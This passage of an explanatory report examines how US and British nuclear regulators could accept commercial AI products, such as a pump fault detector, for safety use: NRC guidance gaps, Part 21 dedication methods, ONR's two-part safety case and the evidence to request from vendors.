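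The NRC does not know the full extent of AI use either. In May 2026 it sought a contractor to inventory how plants use or plan to use AI, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants*. The contract is mainly about cybersecurity, and the contractor will also analyse AI's security risks, compare them with the NRC's existing cybersecurity guide to find gaps, and draft a framework for assessing AI systems. The ceiling for all this work is $250,000, or less than $2,700 for each of the 94 US reactors. At that price the contractor will probably have to rely on what licensees and vendors report, so the inventory would omit an unnoticed detector in version 6.

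### How well the existing guidance fits

In June 2023, the NRC began checking whether its rules were adequate for AI. Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit, did the work and reported in October 2024. It examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet them. According to the NRC's summary, the existing framework is "generally sufficient" for AI, but some areas may need clarification.

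For each guide, the institute asked whether AI could be used within its scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave enough help in evaluating AI. Nuclear Engineering International reported potential gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven of those examined, sorted into eight categories.

| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The wording implies that a person does a task that AI could do |
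| Special computations | Too little guidance on judging calculations that use AI |
| Pre-operational and initial testing | AI systems may need tests beyond those listed |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | Guides aim to keep control rooms fit for people; with AI running the plant, the aim might shift to protecting equipment |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The wording implies that people do this work |
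| Software for safety-related uses | Adequate for AI in general, but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | Certified professionals must do tasks that language models might take on |
| Training and human factors | Unclear whether operators should still train on functions that AI performs |

The category of periodic testing, monitoring and reporting contained the most guides. The pump package would fall into this category if a plant used it in place of a test.

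Most of the regulations do not prescribe how to carry out a calculation, which leaves room for AI. The institute found exceptions in the rules on modelling emergency core cooling and on fracture toughness (a material's resistance to crack growth). These rules call for physics-based models with particular attributes. A vendor that replaced such a model with a neural network trained only on data would probably not comply with the regulation, however well the network performed in tests.

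The institute also saw a need for guidance on how to evaluate calculations that use AI and how much supporting documentation to require, because AI was readily available in commercial and open-source programs. Without that guidance, a licensee using the critical heat flux program could easily find the right rule but would have little basis for deciding what to ask the vendor for.

"Generally sufficient" is therefore a weaker finding than it may sound. The institute compared the wording of rules and guides with possible uses of AI, but a rule can allow a product in principle even if no one can get the evidence to satisfy it. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who led this work at the agency, drew a similar distinction in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*. He considered the regulations flexible enough, but said that verifying that an AI system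 can be explained and interpreted was "a little more nuanced".

### Nine options for guidance

The institute thought it more practical to write new guides on shared problems than to add passages about AI to the old ones. It recommended guidance on data quality, fail-safe design, testing for rare events and documenting computations. It also suggested running a pilot programme and reviewing other agencies' work. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* recorded a related industry request for regulatory "sandboxes", where companies and the NRC could work through safety-related uses together.

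An NRC working group took up these recommendations and weighed nine options, which Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, presented in September 2025. It preferred five:

- a NUREG, which is a formal NRC technical report
- a research information letter, which passes research findings to the staff who do reviews
- interim staff guidance, which tells reviewers how to handle a subject until permanent guidance is ready
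- a desk guide for NRC staff
- a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI

The group was less keen on revising existing guides one by one, relying on consensus standards for AI, making no changes, or starting a new rulemaking. It based this preference on the known uses of AI in nuclear plants and the maturity of the technology.

The group recommended that each subject area choose its own format for guidance instead of sharing one document. A desk guide might suit inspectors, for example, but would not help someone writing a cybersecurity plan. It recommended starting with areas where AI was likely to affect regulated work soon, such as online monitoring. The pump package would be among the early subjects. The group also asked whether the industry would prefer to write the guidance itself.

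Dennis said that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete. He recommended early meetings and sharing draft topical reports until guidance is available. This helps a vendor that has already decided to approach the NRC, but does little for a licensee completing a 50.59 screening alone.

More than a year later, there is little sign of finished guidance. In March 2026 the NRC was still presenting a draft report on its AI tabletop, an exercise in evaluating a condition-monitoring system. The working group had expected to turn the exercise into a research information letter. The NRC's next workshop, on 15 September 2026, covered the agency's own use of AI and its progress on regulatory and technical questions. In early November the NRC published a list of its AI accomplishments, which included that workshop, a steering committee and a strategic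 plan, but no guidance for plants or their suppliers.

The closest match may be the draft guidance that accompanied the July proposal on checking models and simulations. The NRC calls the approach "technology-neutral", so the guidance could presumably apply to a neural network in an analysis code. It would not help with the pump detector, which is not used in the plant's safety analysis.

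## Accepting commercial products for safety use under US rules

A licensee that wants the pump detector only for early warning can buy it much as it buys office software. For safety-related use, it needs either a vendor that develops software under an Appendix B quality programme or a commercial product that has been dedicated. Few vendors that sell mainly to other industries will run an Appendix B programme for a handful of nuclear plants, so a licensee that wants this detector for safety-related use will usually have to dedicate it.

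Part 21 of the NRC's regulations, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (eCFR), defines dedication as an acceptance process that provides "reasonable assurance" that a commercial-grade item will perform its intended safety function. An item that passes is treated as equivalent to one made under Appendix B. The buyer or a third party identifies the item's critical characteristics and verifies them by inspections, tests or analyses after delivery. If that is not enough, they can also visit the supplier or study the item's past performance.

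The present definition dates from 1995 and came from an industry petition. Licensees were finding it hard to buy safety-related parts, and the petitioner told the NRC that the existing rules on commercial-grade items were unworkable, discouraged vendors from keeping up approved quality programmes and led some to refuse to supply parts. The petitioner also expected whoever dedicated an item to be better than its manufacturer at identifying the characteristics it needed for its job, according to the text published by GPO, the US government's printing office. This is a sensible assumption for a relay, because the manufacturer doesn't know that it will start a cooling pump and the buyer can measure how it switches. The buyer of a trained model also knows the job better than the vendor, but the vendor has most of the facts about how the model might fail.

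### The rules and guides in 2026

Part 21 and Appendix B are law. For the practical work, licensees turn to EPRI guides that the NRC has endorsed.

| Rule or guide | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 21 | Definition of dedication; reporting of defects | In force, with amendments from March 2026 |
| Appendix B | Quality assurance for safety-related equipment | In force; Appendix T proposed as an alternative |
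| EPRI 3002002982 (2014) | Dedication of commercial-grade items in general | NRC endorsement in Regulatory Guide 1.164 (2017) |
| EPRI TR-106439 (1996) | Dedication of digital equipment | NRC endorsement in 1997 |
| EPRI 1025243 (2013) | Dedication of design and analysis software | NRC endorsement in Regulatory Guide 1.231 (2017) |

TR-106439 is the closest fit for the pump package, and 1025243 is the closest fit for a program that calculates critical heat flux. The March 2026 amendments extended Part 21 to plants licensed under Part 53, a new set of rules for reactors of any design. Appendix B now also refers to Part 53, according to a copy checked in August 2026, CustomsMobile's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*. The NRC published the most recent of the guide notices in April 2024 for its general guide on dedication, as listed in FR Tracker's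 *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

Appendix T would deal with software more directly than Appendix B does. The NRC reported complaints that Appendix B reflects 1970s technology and does not explicitly address digital systems or software, so applicants rely on guidance and interpret it in different ways. Under Appendix T, a company would have to document and control software throughout its life if the software performs a safety function or if engineers use it to design or analyse equipment. The NRC based Appendix T on ISO 19443, an international quality standard for nuclear suppliers, partly because many vendors outside the nuclear industry are unfamiliar with Appendix B.

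However, an operating plant that buys the pump package could not use Appendix T, because only applicants for new plants would be eligible. It is also unclear how a plant under Appendix T would dedicate a commercial product, since Part 21 defines dedication as equivalence to Appendix B and the proposal does not list Part 21 among the regulations it would change. As of September 2026, the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 26 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

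### Writing down what the detector has to do

Dedication follows much the same steps for a bolt as for a computer. In *VCGD Course Review and Introduction*, training slides from Hanford Vit Plant, a US Energy Department waste plant, the buyer first checks that the item performs a safety function and meets the definition of commercial grade. The buyer then chooses critical characteristics, acceptance criteria and acceptance methods, and documents the reasons for them.

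Suppose the plant has a component cooling pump, which helps carry heat away from safety equipment and must keep running after an accident. The licensee wants to drop a periodic test of this pump and rely on the detector's results instead. It needs the NRC's permission to drop the test, and it must also decide whether the detector is now doing a safety-related job. There is a good case that it is, because Part 21 covers safety-related inspection and testing services as well as hardware, whoever performs them.

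The sales sheet describes the detector as finding pump faults, which is too vague for a safety function. The licensee might write instead that the detector must report any fault on a specified list early enough for staff to repair the pump or switch to another before flow falls below the required level. The list limits what the licensee has to prove. The plant needs another way to find any fault that can disable the pump but is not on the list.

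Next, the licensee works out how the detector could fail at this job and what would happen. It could miss a fault or report it too late. If it monitors two pumps that back each other up, it could miss the same fault in both. A false alarm does less harm, but it may lead staff to take a healthy pump out of service for a while. The detector could also identify the wrong fault, or keep showing "healthy" after a sensor has failed.

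The critical characteristics should cover these failures. Part 21 describes them as "important design, material, and performance characteristics". TR-106439 sorts those of digital equipment into physical, performance and dependability characteristics. Physical characteristics include the model number and connections, and performance characteristics include accuracy and response time. Dependability means that the device will keep working correctly in untested conditions, and the evidence for it comes largely from how the vendor designed the device, controls changes and handles reported errors.

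For the pump detector, the list might look like this. The requirements are illustrative.

| Critical characteristic | Possible requirement | Can the plant verify it without the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The model file and settings are the ones the plant tested | Yes |
| False-alarm rate | At most one false alarm per pump per year | Yes, given enough records from healthy pumps |
| Missed-fault rate | A stated maximum for each listed fault | Only for faults it has on record or can simulate realistically |
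| Valid input range | The training data covered the conditions in which the pump runs | No |
| Behaviour outside that range | The detector gives no verdict and tells staff why | Partly |
| Vendor's handling of errors | The vendor records missed faults and warns its customers | No |

Overall accuracy is not on the list because it can hide missed faults, as it did for the ultrasonic model that missed every crack.

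The fixed version is the easiest characteristic to verify. A computer can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the model file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The check should include the alarm threshold and the code that prepares the sensor readings, since both affect the output. This check proves only that the plant is running the version it tested, but the other results can't be applied without it.

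The valid input range is hard to establish. The plant knows its own pump's flows and temperatures, and the manual may give limits for each reading, but these are often the limits of what the software accepts, and a reviewer can infer little from them about the training data. The detector may accept a temperature of 70°C even if its training data had no examples above 50°C. The plant would most need the detector's verdict after an accident, when the cooling water could be warmer than at any time in normal operation.

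To test behaviour outside the range, the plant can disconnect a sensor or enter an impossible pressure and see what the detector does. Combinations are harder to test, because flow and pressure may each be normal while the pair is one that a healthy pump could not produce. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Southwest Research Institute reviewed the NRC's guidance and concluded that a fail-safe AI system must actively identify anomalous outputs and inputs very different from its training data, and have ways to stop errors from spreading. If the vendor has not built such a check, the licensee can put a simple one in front of the detector. The check would be ordinary code that the licensee's engineers can read, but they would have to guess where to set the limits.

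The amount of evidence needed depends on the job. EFCOG's *Procurement Engineering Task Team FAQ*, from a group of Energy Department contractors, lists considerations such as the item's complexity, the consequence of failure, and whether the safety function is active or passive. A pipe support's function is passive because it only has to stay in place. The detector's function is active and its software is complex, so it would need more evidence than a pipe support, even if the plant had another way to notice a failing pump.

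### Testing the product after delivery

EPRI describes four acceptance methods, and a buyer can use a different one for each critical characteristic. Special tests and inspections, which the buyer carries out or commissions, depend least on the vendor. For example, the buyer of a hundred relays might measure the switching voltage of a sample. Software is easier to sample because all copies of a file are identical, so the results for one copy apply to the rest.

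To test the detector, the licensee could replay a year of recordings from its own pumps and count the false alarms. It could also replay any recordings it has of past failures, add simulated faults, and check that the same readings always produce the same score. Some products may take readings only from live sensors, so the licensee should confirm before buying that the package accepts recorded data.

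The method does not work for the missed-fault rate. A well-run plant has few failures of component cooling pumps to replay, and the vendor may already have used the best public examples for training. Simulated faults are plentiful but may produce cleaner data than real ones. Demonstrating a low rate takes more faults than most plants could collect. Correct results at two test points also do not show that the detector is right between them.

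Tests are therefore good evidence of performance on the cases tested but weak evidence of dependability. The same is true of complex conventional software, so buyers of digital equipment usually combine testing with one of the other methods.

### Visiting the supplier

In a commercial-grade survey, the buyer visits the supplier to check how it controls the critical characteristics the buyer cares about. A general certificate does not replace this check. If the hardness of a steel part is critical, for example, the buyer looks at how the supplier controls heat treatment and whether it follows its own procedure.

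A survey for the pump detector would concentrate on data. The surveyor could choose twenty records labelled "seal failure" and ask for the maintenance reports that confirm them. They could also check that the vendor kept its test records out of training, can identify the exact data used to build the current version, and requires a retrained model to pass the old tests before release. A survey is probably the best method for checking the valid input range, since the surveyor can compare the training records with the plant's operating conditions. The surveyor would also see how the vendor handles complaints about missed faults.

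The vendor may refuse to let a nuclear utility read its files. A small vendor with many industrial customers has little to gain from agreeing. Several utilities could share one survey, which would make the request worth more to the vendor and cost each utility less.

A survey also covers only the company that agreed to it. In 1989, during a wave of counterfeit parts, the NRC warned licensees in Generic Letter 89-02 not to accept parts from a distributor on the basis of a survey unless the survey included the manufacturer. A vendor that downloads a base model and adapts it is partly a distributor. If nobody knows who made the base model or what went into it, the surveyor cannot extend the survey beyond the vendor.

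Even when a vendor cooperates and has its own data, nobody can yet calculate from its careful labelling and version control how many faults a model will miss, although these practices make a bad model less likely. By contrast, a metallurgist can say what good furnace control at a factory implies for the steel. An independent certificate could save the buyer some of the work of a survey, but whoever issues it has the same difficulty.

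### Watching the product being made

Source verification means the buyer checks the item at the supplier's premises before it ships, often during production. The buyer and supplier agree on hold points, where work stops until the buyer has inspected it. This method suits features such as a weld that later parts will cover, because nobody can inspect the weld properly after delivery.

For a trained model, the useful hold points are before and after training. The buyer could check the labels before the vendor finalizes the training data, and watch the final test on records the vendor has not used. Watching the training itself has little value. An inspector can reject a bad weld on sight, but someone watching training sees only the error gradually fall, which happens for poor models too.

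The pump detector was finished before the plant became a customer, so all the hold points have passed. The vendor could retrain the model with the buyer present, but the result might differ from the product on sale, and the plant would then have to buy and test that special version. Source verification is more practical where the vendor tunes a model to each plant, as Curtiss-Wright does with some of its monitoring models. The licensee can then help choose the records and decide which periods of operation count as healthy.

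Either way, the verification covers only the version the buyer watched. The next retraining would need another visit.

### Relying on the product's record

The last method uses the performance record of the item or its supplier. If hundreds of plants have used a valve for twenty years and reported few failures, that counts in its favour. In the 1989 letter, the NRC allowed licensees to rely on a record alone only if the data came from across the industry and applied directly to the item's critical characteristics and intended safety use. An audit also had to confirm that the manufacturer controlled changes to the item's design, process and materials.

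To prove dependability by this method, a vendor of monitoring software would have to show how long each version of its model was in service and on what kinds of pumps. Vendors often have many installations, so this may look like the easiest method, but a record built up over six versions doesn't establish that the sixth is dependable. Trueflaw's flaw finder, for example, performed differently after a single update.

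A vendor's performance record can also omit failures that customers didn't notice. Somebody usually finds out when a valve sticks, but when the detector misses a worn seal, the customer may replace the seal at the next overhaul without comparing its condition with what the software reported. The vendor's records then show another year without complaints. The record is much stronger evidence if customers routinely opened the pumps and reported what they found. It is also more trustworthy for false alarms, because customers have every reason to complain about those. Even a good record provides little evidence about the plant's use unless the customers' use closely matches it.

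### Programs for design and analysis

The critical heat flux program is different because it is never connected to the plant. But Part 21 treats safety-related analysis as part of the equipment it supports, so a licensee that relies on the program's results must control the program's quality. Report 1025243 applies the same dedication process to such programs. Their critical characteristics would include the version, the range of conditions in which the program is valid, and the accuracy of its results.

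This could be an easier case for AI than the pump detector. The program predicts a physical quantity that laboratories have measured many times, so the licensee can run it on a large set of experiments and calculate the error for each. An engineer can also specify the range of its inputs, such as pressure, flow and tube diameter. However, the vendor may have trained the network on the same experiments, in which case good results on them would not show that it works well elsewhere. Only the vendor knows which experiments it used for training, so the licensee's tests would be much more convincing if the vendor disclosed the list.

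Engineers can also check an important result with a conventional formula or another program, so they don't have to depend on the network for it. They usually have time to do this before anyone changes the plant. The pump detector's users can't recalculate its result in the same way, and they may not know that a "healthy" result needs checking.

### Keeping the record, and reporting defects

Dedication ends when the licensee designates the item for use as a basic component, Part 21's term for safety-related equipment and related services. The dedication file should record why the licensee chose each critical characteristic, how the licensee verified it, and the result. The NRC has an inspection procedure for dedicated items, under which it samples the licensee's work and evaluates whether that work gives reasonable assurance. The NRC does not approve each dedication beforehand, so an inspector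 may first see the file after the detector has been in service for some time.

The company that dedicates an item, which can be the licensee, a specialist firm or the manufacturer, also takes over the duty to look for defects in it and report them. Suppliers are exempt from Part 21 to the extent that they supply commercial-grade items. If the pump vendor learns from a paper mill that its detector misses a certain seal fault, it has no duty under Part 21 to tell the NRC or the nuclear plant. It may report the fault voluntarily, but the licensee would be wise to have the purchase contract require the vendor to warn it of such faults.

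Suppose a dedicated detector shows a component cooling pump as healthy and the pump then fails. The licensee has to determine whether this was a deviation and whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a major reduction in the protection of the public. The deadlines, as given in eCFR, are:

- 60 days from documenting the deviation to finish the evaluation or send the NRC an interim report
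- five working days after the evaluation to inform a director or responsible officer of a defect
- two days from then to notify the NRC, and 30 days to send a written report

A licensee that operates a plant can meet this duty by evaluating and reporting the problem under the separate event-reporting rules for reactors.

Trained models fit awkwardly into this scheme because Part 21 defines a deviation as a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. For a relay, one failure to switch is a departure. If the detector's contract allows it to miss 5 percent of seal faults, a single miss is within the requirement, and it could take years of misses to show that the rate exceeds 5 percent. If the contract requires it to detect seal faults without giving a rate, every miss is a deviation that the licensee has to evaluate, even though everyone knew there would be some. A better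 contract might set a maximum miss rate and also name certain severe faults that the detector must never miss, so that missing one of them would trigger an evaluation immediately.

Who dedicates the product also affects how widely plants are warned of a defect. When a licensee dedicates its own copy, other plants with the same model learn of a defect mainly through the licensee's report to the NRC. The NRC reviews such reports for problems that could affect many plants, and an error in a trained model is likely to be one, since every copy has it. A specialist firm that dedicates the detector and sells it to several plants must keep a list of its buyers for ten years. If the firm finds a deviation it cannot evaluate, which may well happen if the vendor won't let it examine the model, it must inform those buyers within five working days.

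The NRC's September 2026 proposal would revise these reporting rules. Comments were due by 9 November, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regs Get a Speedy Green Light for Reactor Reviews*. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timetable listed 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule. Until then, the existing duties and deadlines apply.

### Is dedication enough for a trained model?

Those who think dedication can work for AI can point out that it never required the buyer to understand everything inside a product. Licensees already dedicate digital devices with software they did not write. They identify what the device has to do, verify the properties that matter and accept some uncertainty, because the standard is reasonable assurance. Muhlheim and colleagues argued similarly in 2023 that AI needs a digital platform and so must meet the requirements for instrumentation and control systems,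 the electronics that measure and operate a plant. Southwest Research Institute similarly considers the NRC's guides on safety-related software broadly adequate for AI.

The opposing argument is that a trained model's dependability is hard to verify. Reviewers of conventional software have long experience judging written requirements, code reviews and tests, and they broadly agree on what good work looks like. A trained model has no complete requirement to trace and no readable rule to review, and the profession has not agreed on what should replace them. The institute's findings also support this argument. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it found no widely accepted standards for AI and considered it difficult to derive practical guidance from the existing ones. A licensee can list dependability as a critical characteristic, but it has no accepted number or procedure for verifying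 it.

Part 21's definition of a commercial-grade item excludes products that need inspections during design and manufacture to make sure that defects are found and corrected. It describes these as cases where "one or more critical characteristics of the item cannot be verified". If a trained model's dependability is critical and nobody can verify it, then on a strict reading the model cannot be dedicated. The vendor would have to develop it under Appendix B, which the buyer of a commercial product was trying to avoid, and Appendix B would not provide a way to measure the model's dependability either.

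This reading may be too strict. Part 21 also lets the buyer survey the supplier and witness work at hold points, so a product may still be eligible for dedication even if the buyer needs to look at how the vendor made it. The exclusion should apply only if none of the available methods can verify the characteristic. For the critical heat flux program, a licensee with the list of training experiments could probably make a reasonable case for dedication, because it can measure errors across the range in which engineers will use the program and restrict use to that range.

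The pump detector is a much weaker candidate for dedication as a replacement for a test. Without the vendor's help, the licensee cannot verify the valid input range or most of the missed-fault rate, and should not dedicate the detector. With full access to the vendor's records, the licensee could verify the range and better estimate the missed faults, but would still have to argue that the detector will recognise a worn seal that looks different from the ones on file. The existing dedication procedure is therefore sufficient, but the evidence it requires is harder to obtain than its supporters assume. When Muhlheim and colleagues wrote, there was little experience to settle the matter because plants were concentrating on uses of AI that were not safety-related.

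## Evidence about how the supplier built the product

Under US dedication, a licensee usually looks into a supplier's working methods when its own tests leave a gap. In Britain, those methods are part of the case from the start. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, divides the case into two parts. In the first, called production excellence, the licensee shows that the supplier specified, built and tested the system to good standards. In the second, called independent confidence-building measures, people independent of the supplier examine the finished system.

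### The British two-part case

ONR wants both parts because software is usually too complex for engineers to predict its failure rate with the methods they use for valves. To show production excellence, the supplier must have followed accepted standards for safety software under a modern quality system and tested every function. People who did not design the system must have checked it before delivery. The independent team then examines the final version, preferably with different methods from the supplier's, and judges whether the supplier's tests were adequate. Strong evidence for one part can reduce the work needed on the other, but both have to be sound.

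A licensee generally needs this case if it claims that a system will fail less often than about three times in ten when called on. For example, a licensee whose safety case relies on the pump detector to catch nine real faults in ten is claiming one failure in ten demands, which belongs in the lowest of three safety classes.

| Class | Usual claim | Best claim ONR would accept | Typical analysis of the source code |
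|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 failure in 10 demands | 1 in 100 | Design review |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Also how control and data flow through the program |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Also formal inspections, boundary values and run-time errors |

A licensee can't avoid the two-part case by making small claims for several tools. If it claims a little credit for each of three monitoring products in the same accident sequence, ONR expects the combined claim to be no better than about one failure in ten, because the same software error could affect all of them.

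Suppliers rarely have perfect records, so ONR lets a licensee make up for gaps in production excellence with compensating activities that target the specific weakness. These activities don't count as independent checks. If the licensee analyses the source code to make up for poor design documents, the independent team can analyse the code again but should use a different tool.

If the independent team finds many faults, the licensee has to fix them, go back through the production process to see whether it introduced similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system.

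### Emphasis and "smart" instruments

ONR applies the same approach to "smart" instruments, such as pressure transmitters and relays with a small computer inside. The buyer can adjust some settings but can't change what the instrument does. Smart instruments are simpler than most computer systems, but much of the evidence about them is the manufacturer's commercial secret. They can also contain more software than you would expect from their function. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) mentions a sensor with 16,000 lines of code for sensing and another 100,000 for communications.

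Few manufacturers develop such products to nuclear standards. British licensees therefore compare the manufacturers' work with IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in any industry. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with more demanding development methods at the higher levels. A group of licensees turned the standard into Emphasis, a questionnaire of more than 300 questions about quality management, hardware and software. The manufacturer answers each question briefly and supplies evidence, which assessors check.

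*Emphasis Class 1 and Class 2 Assessment* (Saopraseuth, Wienhold and colleagues, 2019) describes how this worked for two Rosemount transmitters made by Emerson. The company supplied more than 150 documents for each product. The transmitters already had approvals from over 20 agencies and self-certifications, but Emerson found the Emphasis assessment more thorough than its other audits. Saopraseuth, Wienhold and their colleagues work for Emerson and for Adelard, which carried out the assessment, so both companies had reason to speak well of it.

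The remedy for a poor answer depends on what is missing. A manufacturer without formal version control must introduce it. If the manufacturer can't show that its tests cover the requirements, it must trace each requirement to a test and justify any it did not test directly. If the design documents are missing but the source code is available, the licensee can work backwards from the code to show what it does.

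R.T. Pearce, an engineer at the Sellafield nuclear site, described early assessments in Nuclear Engineering International. Each cost £50,000 to £100,000 per instrument and could take up to a year, most of which was spent getting the supplier to agree. The assessment itself usually took five days. Suppliers worried about their intellectual property and the cost, and some licensees paid for the suppliers' time. Suppliers became more willing once they found that an assessment helped them sell more instruments. Licensees also exchanged assessments, though each still had to show that the result applied to its own plant.

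### What happens when the product contains a trained model

The task force, whose members include the British and Canadian regulators, says its positions still apply to AI and machine learning. Its definition of software includes all data that determine a system's calculations, which would cover the numbers a model learns in training. This puts the model within scope but does not establish how to apply rules written for ordinary programs to it.

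Adelard has long worked with Emphasis, both carrying out assessments and redeveloping the questionnaire as a web application. In its 2026 study for ONR, Adelard expects AI to go through the same two-part case and finds problems with both parts.

For production excellence, there is little agreement on what counts as good practice. Developers of trained models often work by experiment, and their methods vary with the algorithm, the data and the computers available. A standard written today could soon be out of date. Adelard also doubts that compliance would prove much. In ordinary development, each stage is a chance to catch errors from the one before, as when a programmer notices a contradiction in the design. Training has no such readable stages between the written requirement and the finished model.

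Of the three Emphasis remedies, version control works well for a trained model if it also covers the data, training settings and alarm threshold. Tracing requirements to tests works only in part, because the vendor can show that it tested for seal faults but not that the tests covered every form a seal fault can take. Working backwards from the code fails for the model itself, because reviewers can't read a rule from its trained numbers.

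Independent assessment is also harder, because the team can analyse the ordinary code around the model but can often do little with the model itself except test it from the outside. ONR's response to faults also suits AI poorly. Many faults in conventional software suggest careless production, but even a carefully trained model will make mistakes. It would make more sense to compare the independent test results with the vendor's. If the vendor reported that the model missed 5 percent of seal faults and the independent team measures 6 percent on similar pumps, the vendor's results look credible. A result of 25 percent would suggest that the vendor's test data were too easy or had leaked into training.

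Adelard's route map suggests that ONR consider replacing the two parts with a more detailed structure of claims, arguments and evidence. The licensee would start with a claim such as "the training data covered this pump's operating conditions", divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. This would show more clearly which claims the vendor's files support. It would not create evidence the vendor lacks, and for now it is a research proposal.

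### What to ask the supplier for

The task force lists 16 kinds of information for judging a control platform, the hardware and software from which engineers build plant systems. These include design drawings, test records, past failures and staff qualifications. The list does not mention training data, the most important item, by name, so a licensee that copied the list into a contract for the pump package could fail to ask for that data.

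Six requests would cover most of what a reviewer needs. There is little public evidence on how often AI vendors agree to them, but a reviewer can judge how much of a burden each would be for the vendor.

The buyer first asks for the product's intended use and its valid input range, which is often narrower than the limits in the manual. The vendor should state which types and sizes of pump and which faults the detector covers, and whether it works during start-up or only in steady running. Vendors have a sales reason to keep this vague, but stating it reveals few secrets, so a buyer who insists has a good chance of getting it.

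Information about where the training data came from and how it was selected is harder to obtain, because the vendor may have no right to share other customers' records. A summary would still help if it gave the number of pumps, the number of confirmed faults of each type, and the shares of the data that came from real plants, purchased collections and simulations. Adelard considers it difficult to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, because small simplifications in the simulation can affect the model unpredictably.

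The summary should also explain what data the vendor added or removed. Developers often remove outliers, which in pump records might be the first signs of a failing bearing. They may also include far more faults than occur in practice so that the model learns to recognise them. This is sensible, but a detector trained on equal numbers of healthy and failing pumps may raise too many alarms at a plant where almost all pumps are healthy.

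The plant needs test results broken down by fault type. Suppose the vendor tested a detector on 1,000 records, 20 of them with faults. The detector raised 30 alarms, of which 15 were real. It was right about 980 records, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy. But its recall, the share of real faults it found, was only 75 percent, and its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 50 percent. None of these figures would show whether all five missed faults were worn seals.

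Most vendors have these results but may not want to reveal that the test contained only three seal failures. The licensee should also ask how often the developers adjusted the model after seeing its score on the same test. Adelard warns that repeated adjustment can fit the model to the test cases, so that the final score overstates how good the model is.

Known failures may reveal a weakness that the vendor's tests missed. Software companies often publish lists of bugs, but a pump fault that the software missed may never appear on them, because the program ran as designed. Vendors may also fear legal claims if they admit that their software missed faults. A licensee could ask for a list of failures by pump type and fault, without customers' names.

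The vendor should be able to identify any base model it started from, including the exact version, with almost no effort. The licensee can then look for published problems with that model and find out whether a second product uses the same model.

The last request is for the change history. Release notes are often too vague to show whether the vendor retrained the model, moved the threshold or changed how the package cleans sensor readings, so the history should describe each change and include the results of running the old tests on the new version. A vendor with good version control can produce this record easily, so being unable to produce it shows a serious gap in production excellence.

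If a vendor will answer only two of these requests, the valid range and the results by fault type are probably the best choices. With them, the licensee can see where the detector might work and how often it has worked, and an independent team has something to check. The other items help explain why a result is good or bad.

### Certificates and legal files

A certificate can save the supplier and its customers work, because the supplier opens its files once and many customers use the result. The task force accepts certificates as supporting evidence but warns that buyers sometimes assume a certified device is safe in every application. It wants the certificate to identify the version, functions, assumptions and limits covered, and it wants the licensee and regulator to have the detailed report. It also requires the licensee to be competent to judge the evidence itself.

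| Document | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SIL certificate under IEC 61508 | An assessor checked a particular version against the standard | Whether the product suits the plant, and often whether the assessor looked at the trained model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a working management system for AI | How well any particular model performs |
| Reference to ISO/IEC TR 5469 | The vendor used published advice on AI and safety | Whether the product meets any requirement, since the report sets none |
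| Declaration under the EU AI Act | The vendor declares that a high-risk AI system meets the Act | Whether an outsider checked it, and whether it is fit for nuclear use |

SIL certificates have the clearest role in US nuclear practice. In Regulatory Guide 1.250, published in 2022, the NRC endorsed an industry method called NEI 17-06, with clarifications. Under this method, a licensee dedicating digital equipment can use a SIL certificate from an accredited certifier as evidence of dependability, instead of surveying the supplier itself. The licensee still has to check that the equipment can do the specific job the plant needs it for.

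The assessor might have certified the pump package's sensor hardware and fixed alarms but not its fault detector. Even a certificate for the whole package may be weak evidence about the detector's model, because IEC 61508 was written for software with a specification. Its 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A buyer should therefore ask how the assessor treated the model before relying on the certificate as evidence about it.

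ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certified vendor should have assigned responsibilities and assessed risks, so it is more likely to have the records covered by the six requests. But a vendor could follow the standard and still sell a detector that misses worn seals.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals more directly with safety. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that they can't cover but for which engineers can identify suitable extra measures, and technology for which engineers can't yet identify such measures. A small decision tree might be in the first class, but a neural network would probably be in one of the others. The follow-on project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide requirements. In March 2026 Adelard still considered AI standards too immature to be a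 solid basis for assessing a product.

The EU AI Act could eventually produce the most useful documentation. It treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in electricity supply, among other uses. A pump tool that only gives early warnings may not count as a safety component. The vendor of a high-risk system must document the system's purpose, how the training data was obtained, selected and labelled, the test results and any later changes. These requirements are close to the list above. Authorities can demand all of this documentation, but the customer is entitled only to instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limits. For most high-risk uses, the vendor assesses its own compliance.

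These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A licensee buying the pump package now shouldn't count on the file being ready. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. These companies must give documentation to firms that build on their models, which should help the vendor of a troubleshooting chatbot answer questions about its base model. British and US licensees have no rights under the Act as such, but they can ask a vendor that sells in the EU for the same documents.

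### Rules for devices with a simple job

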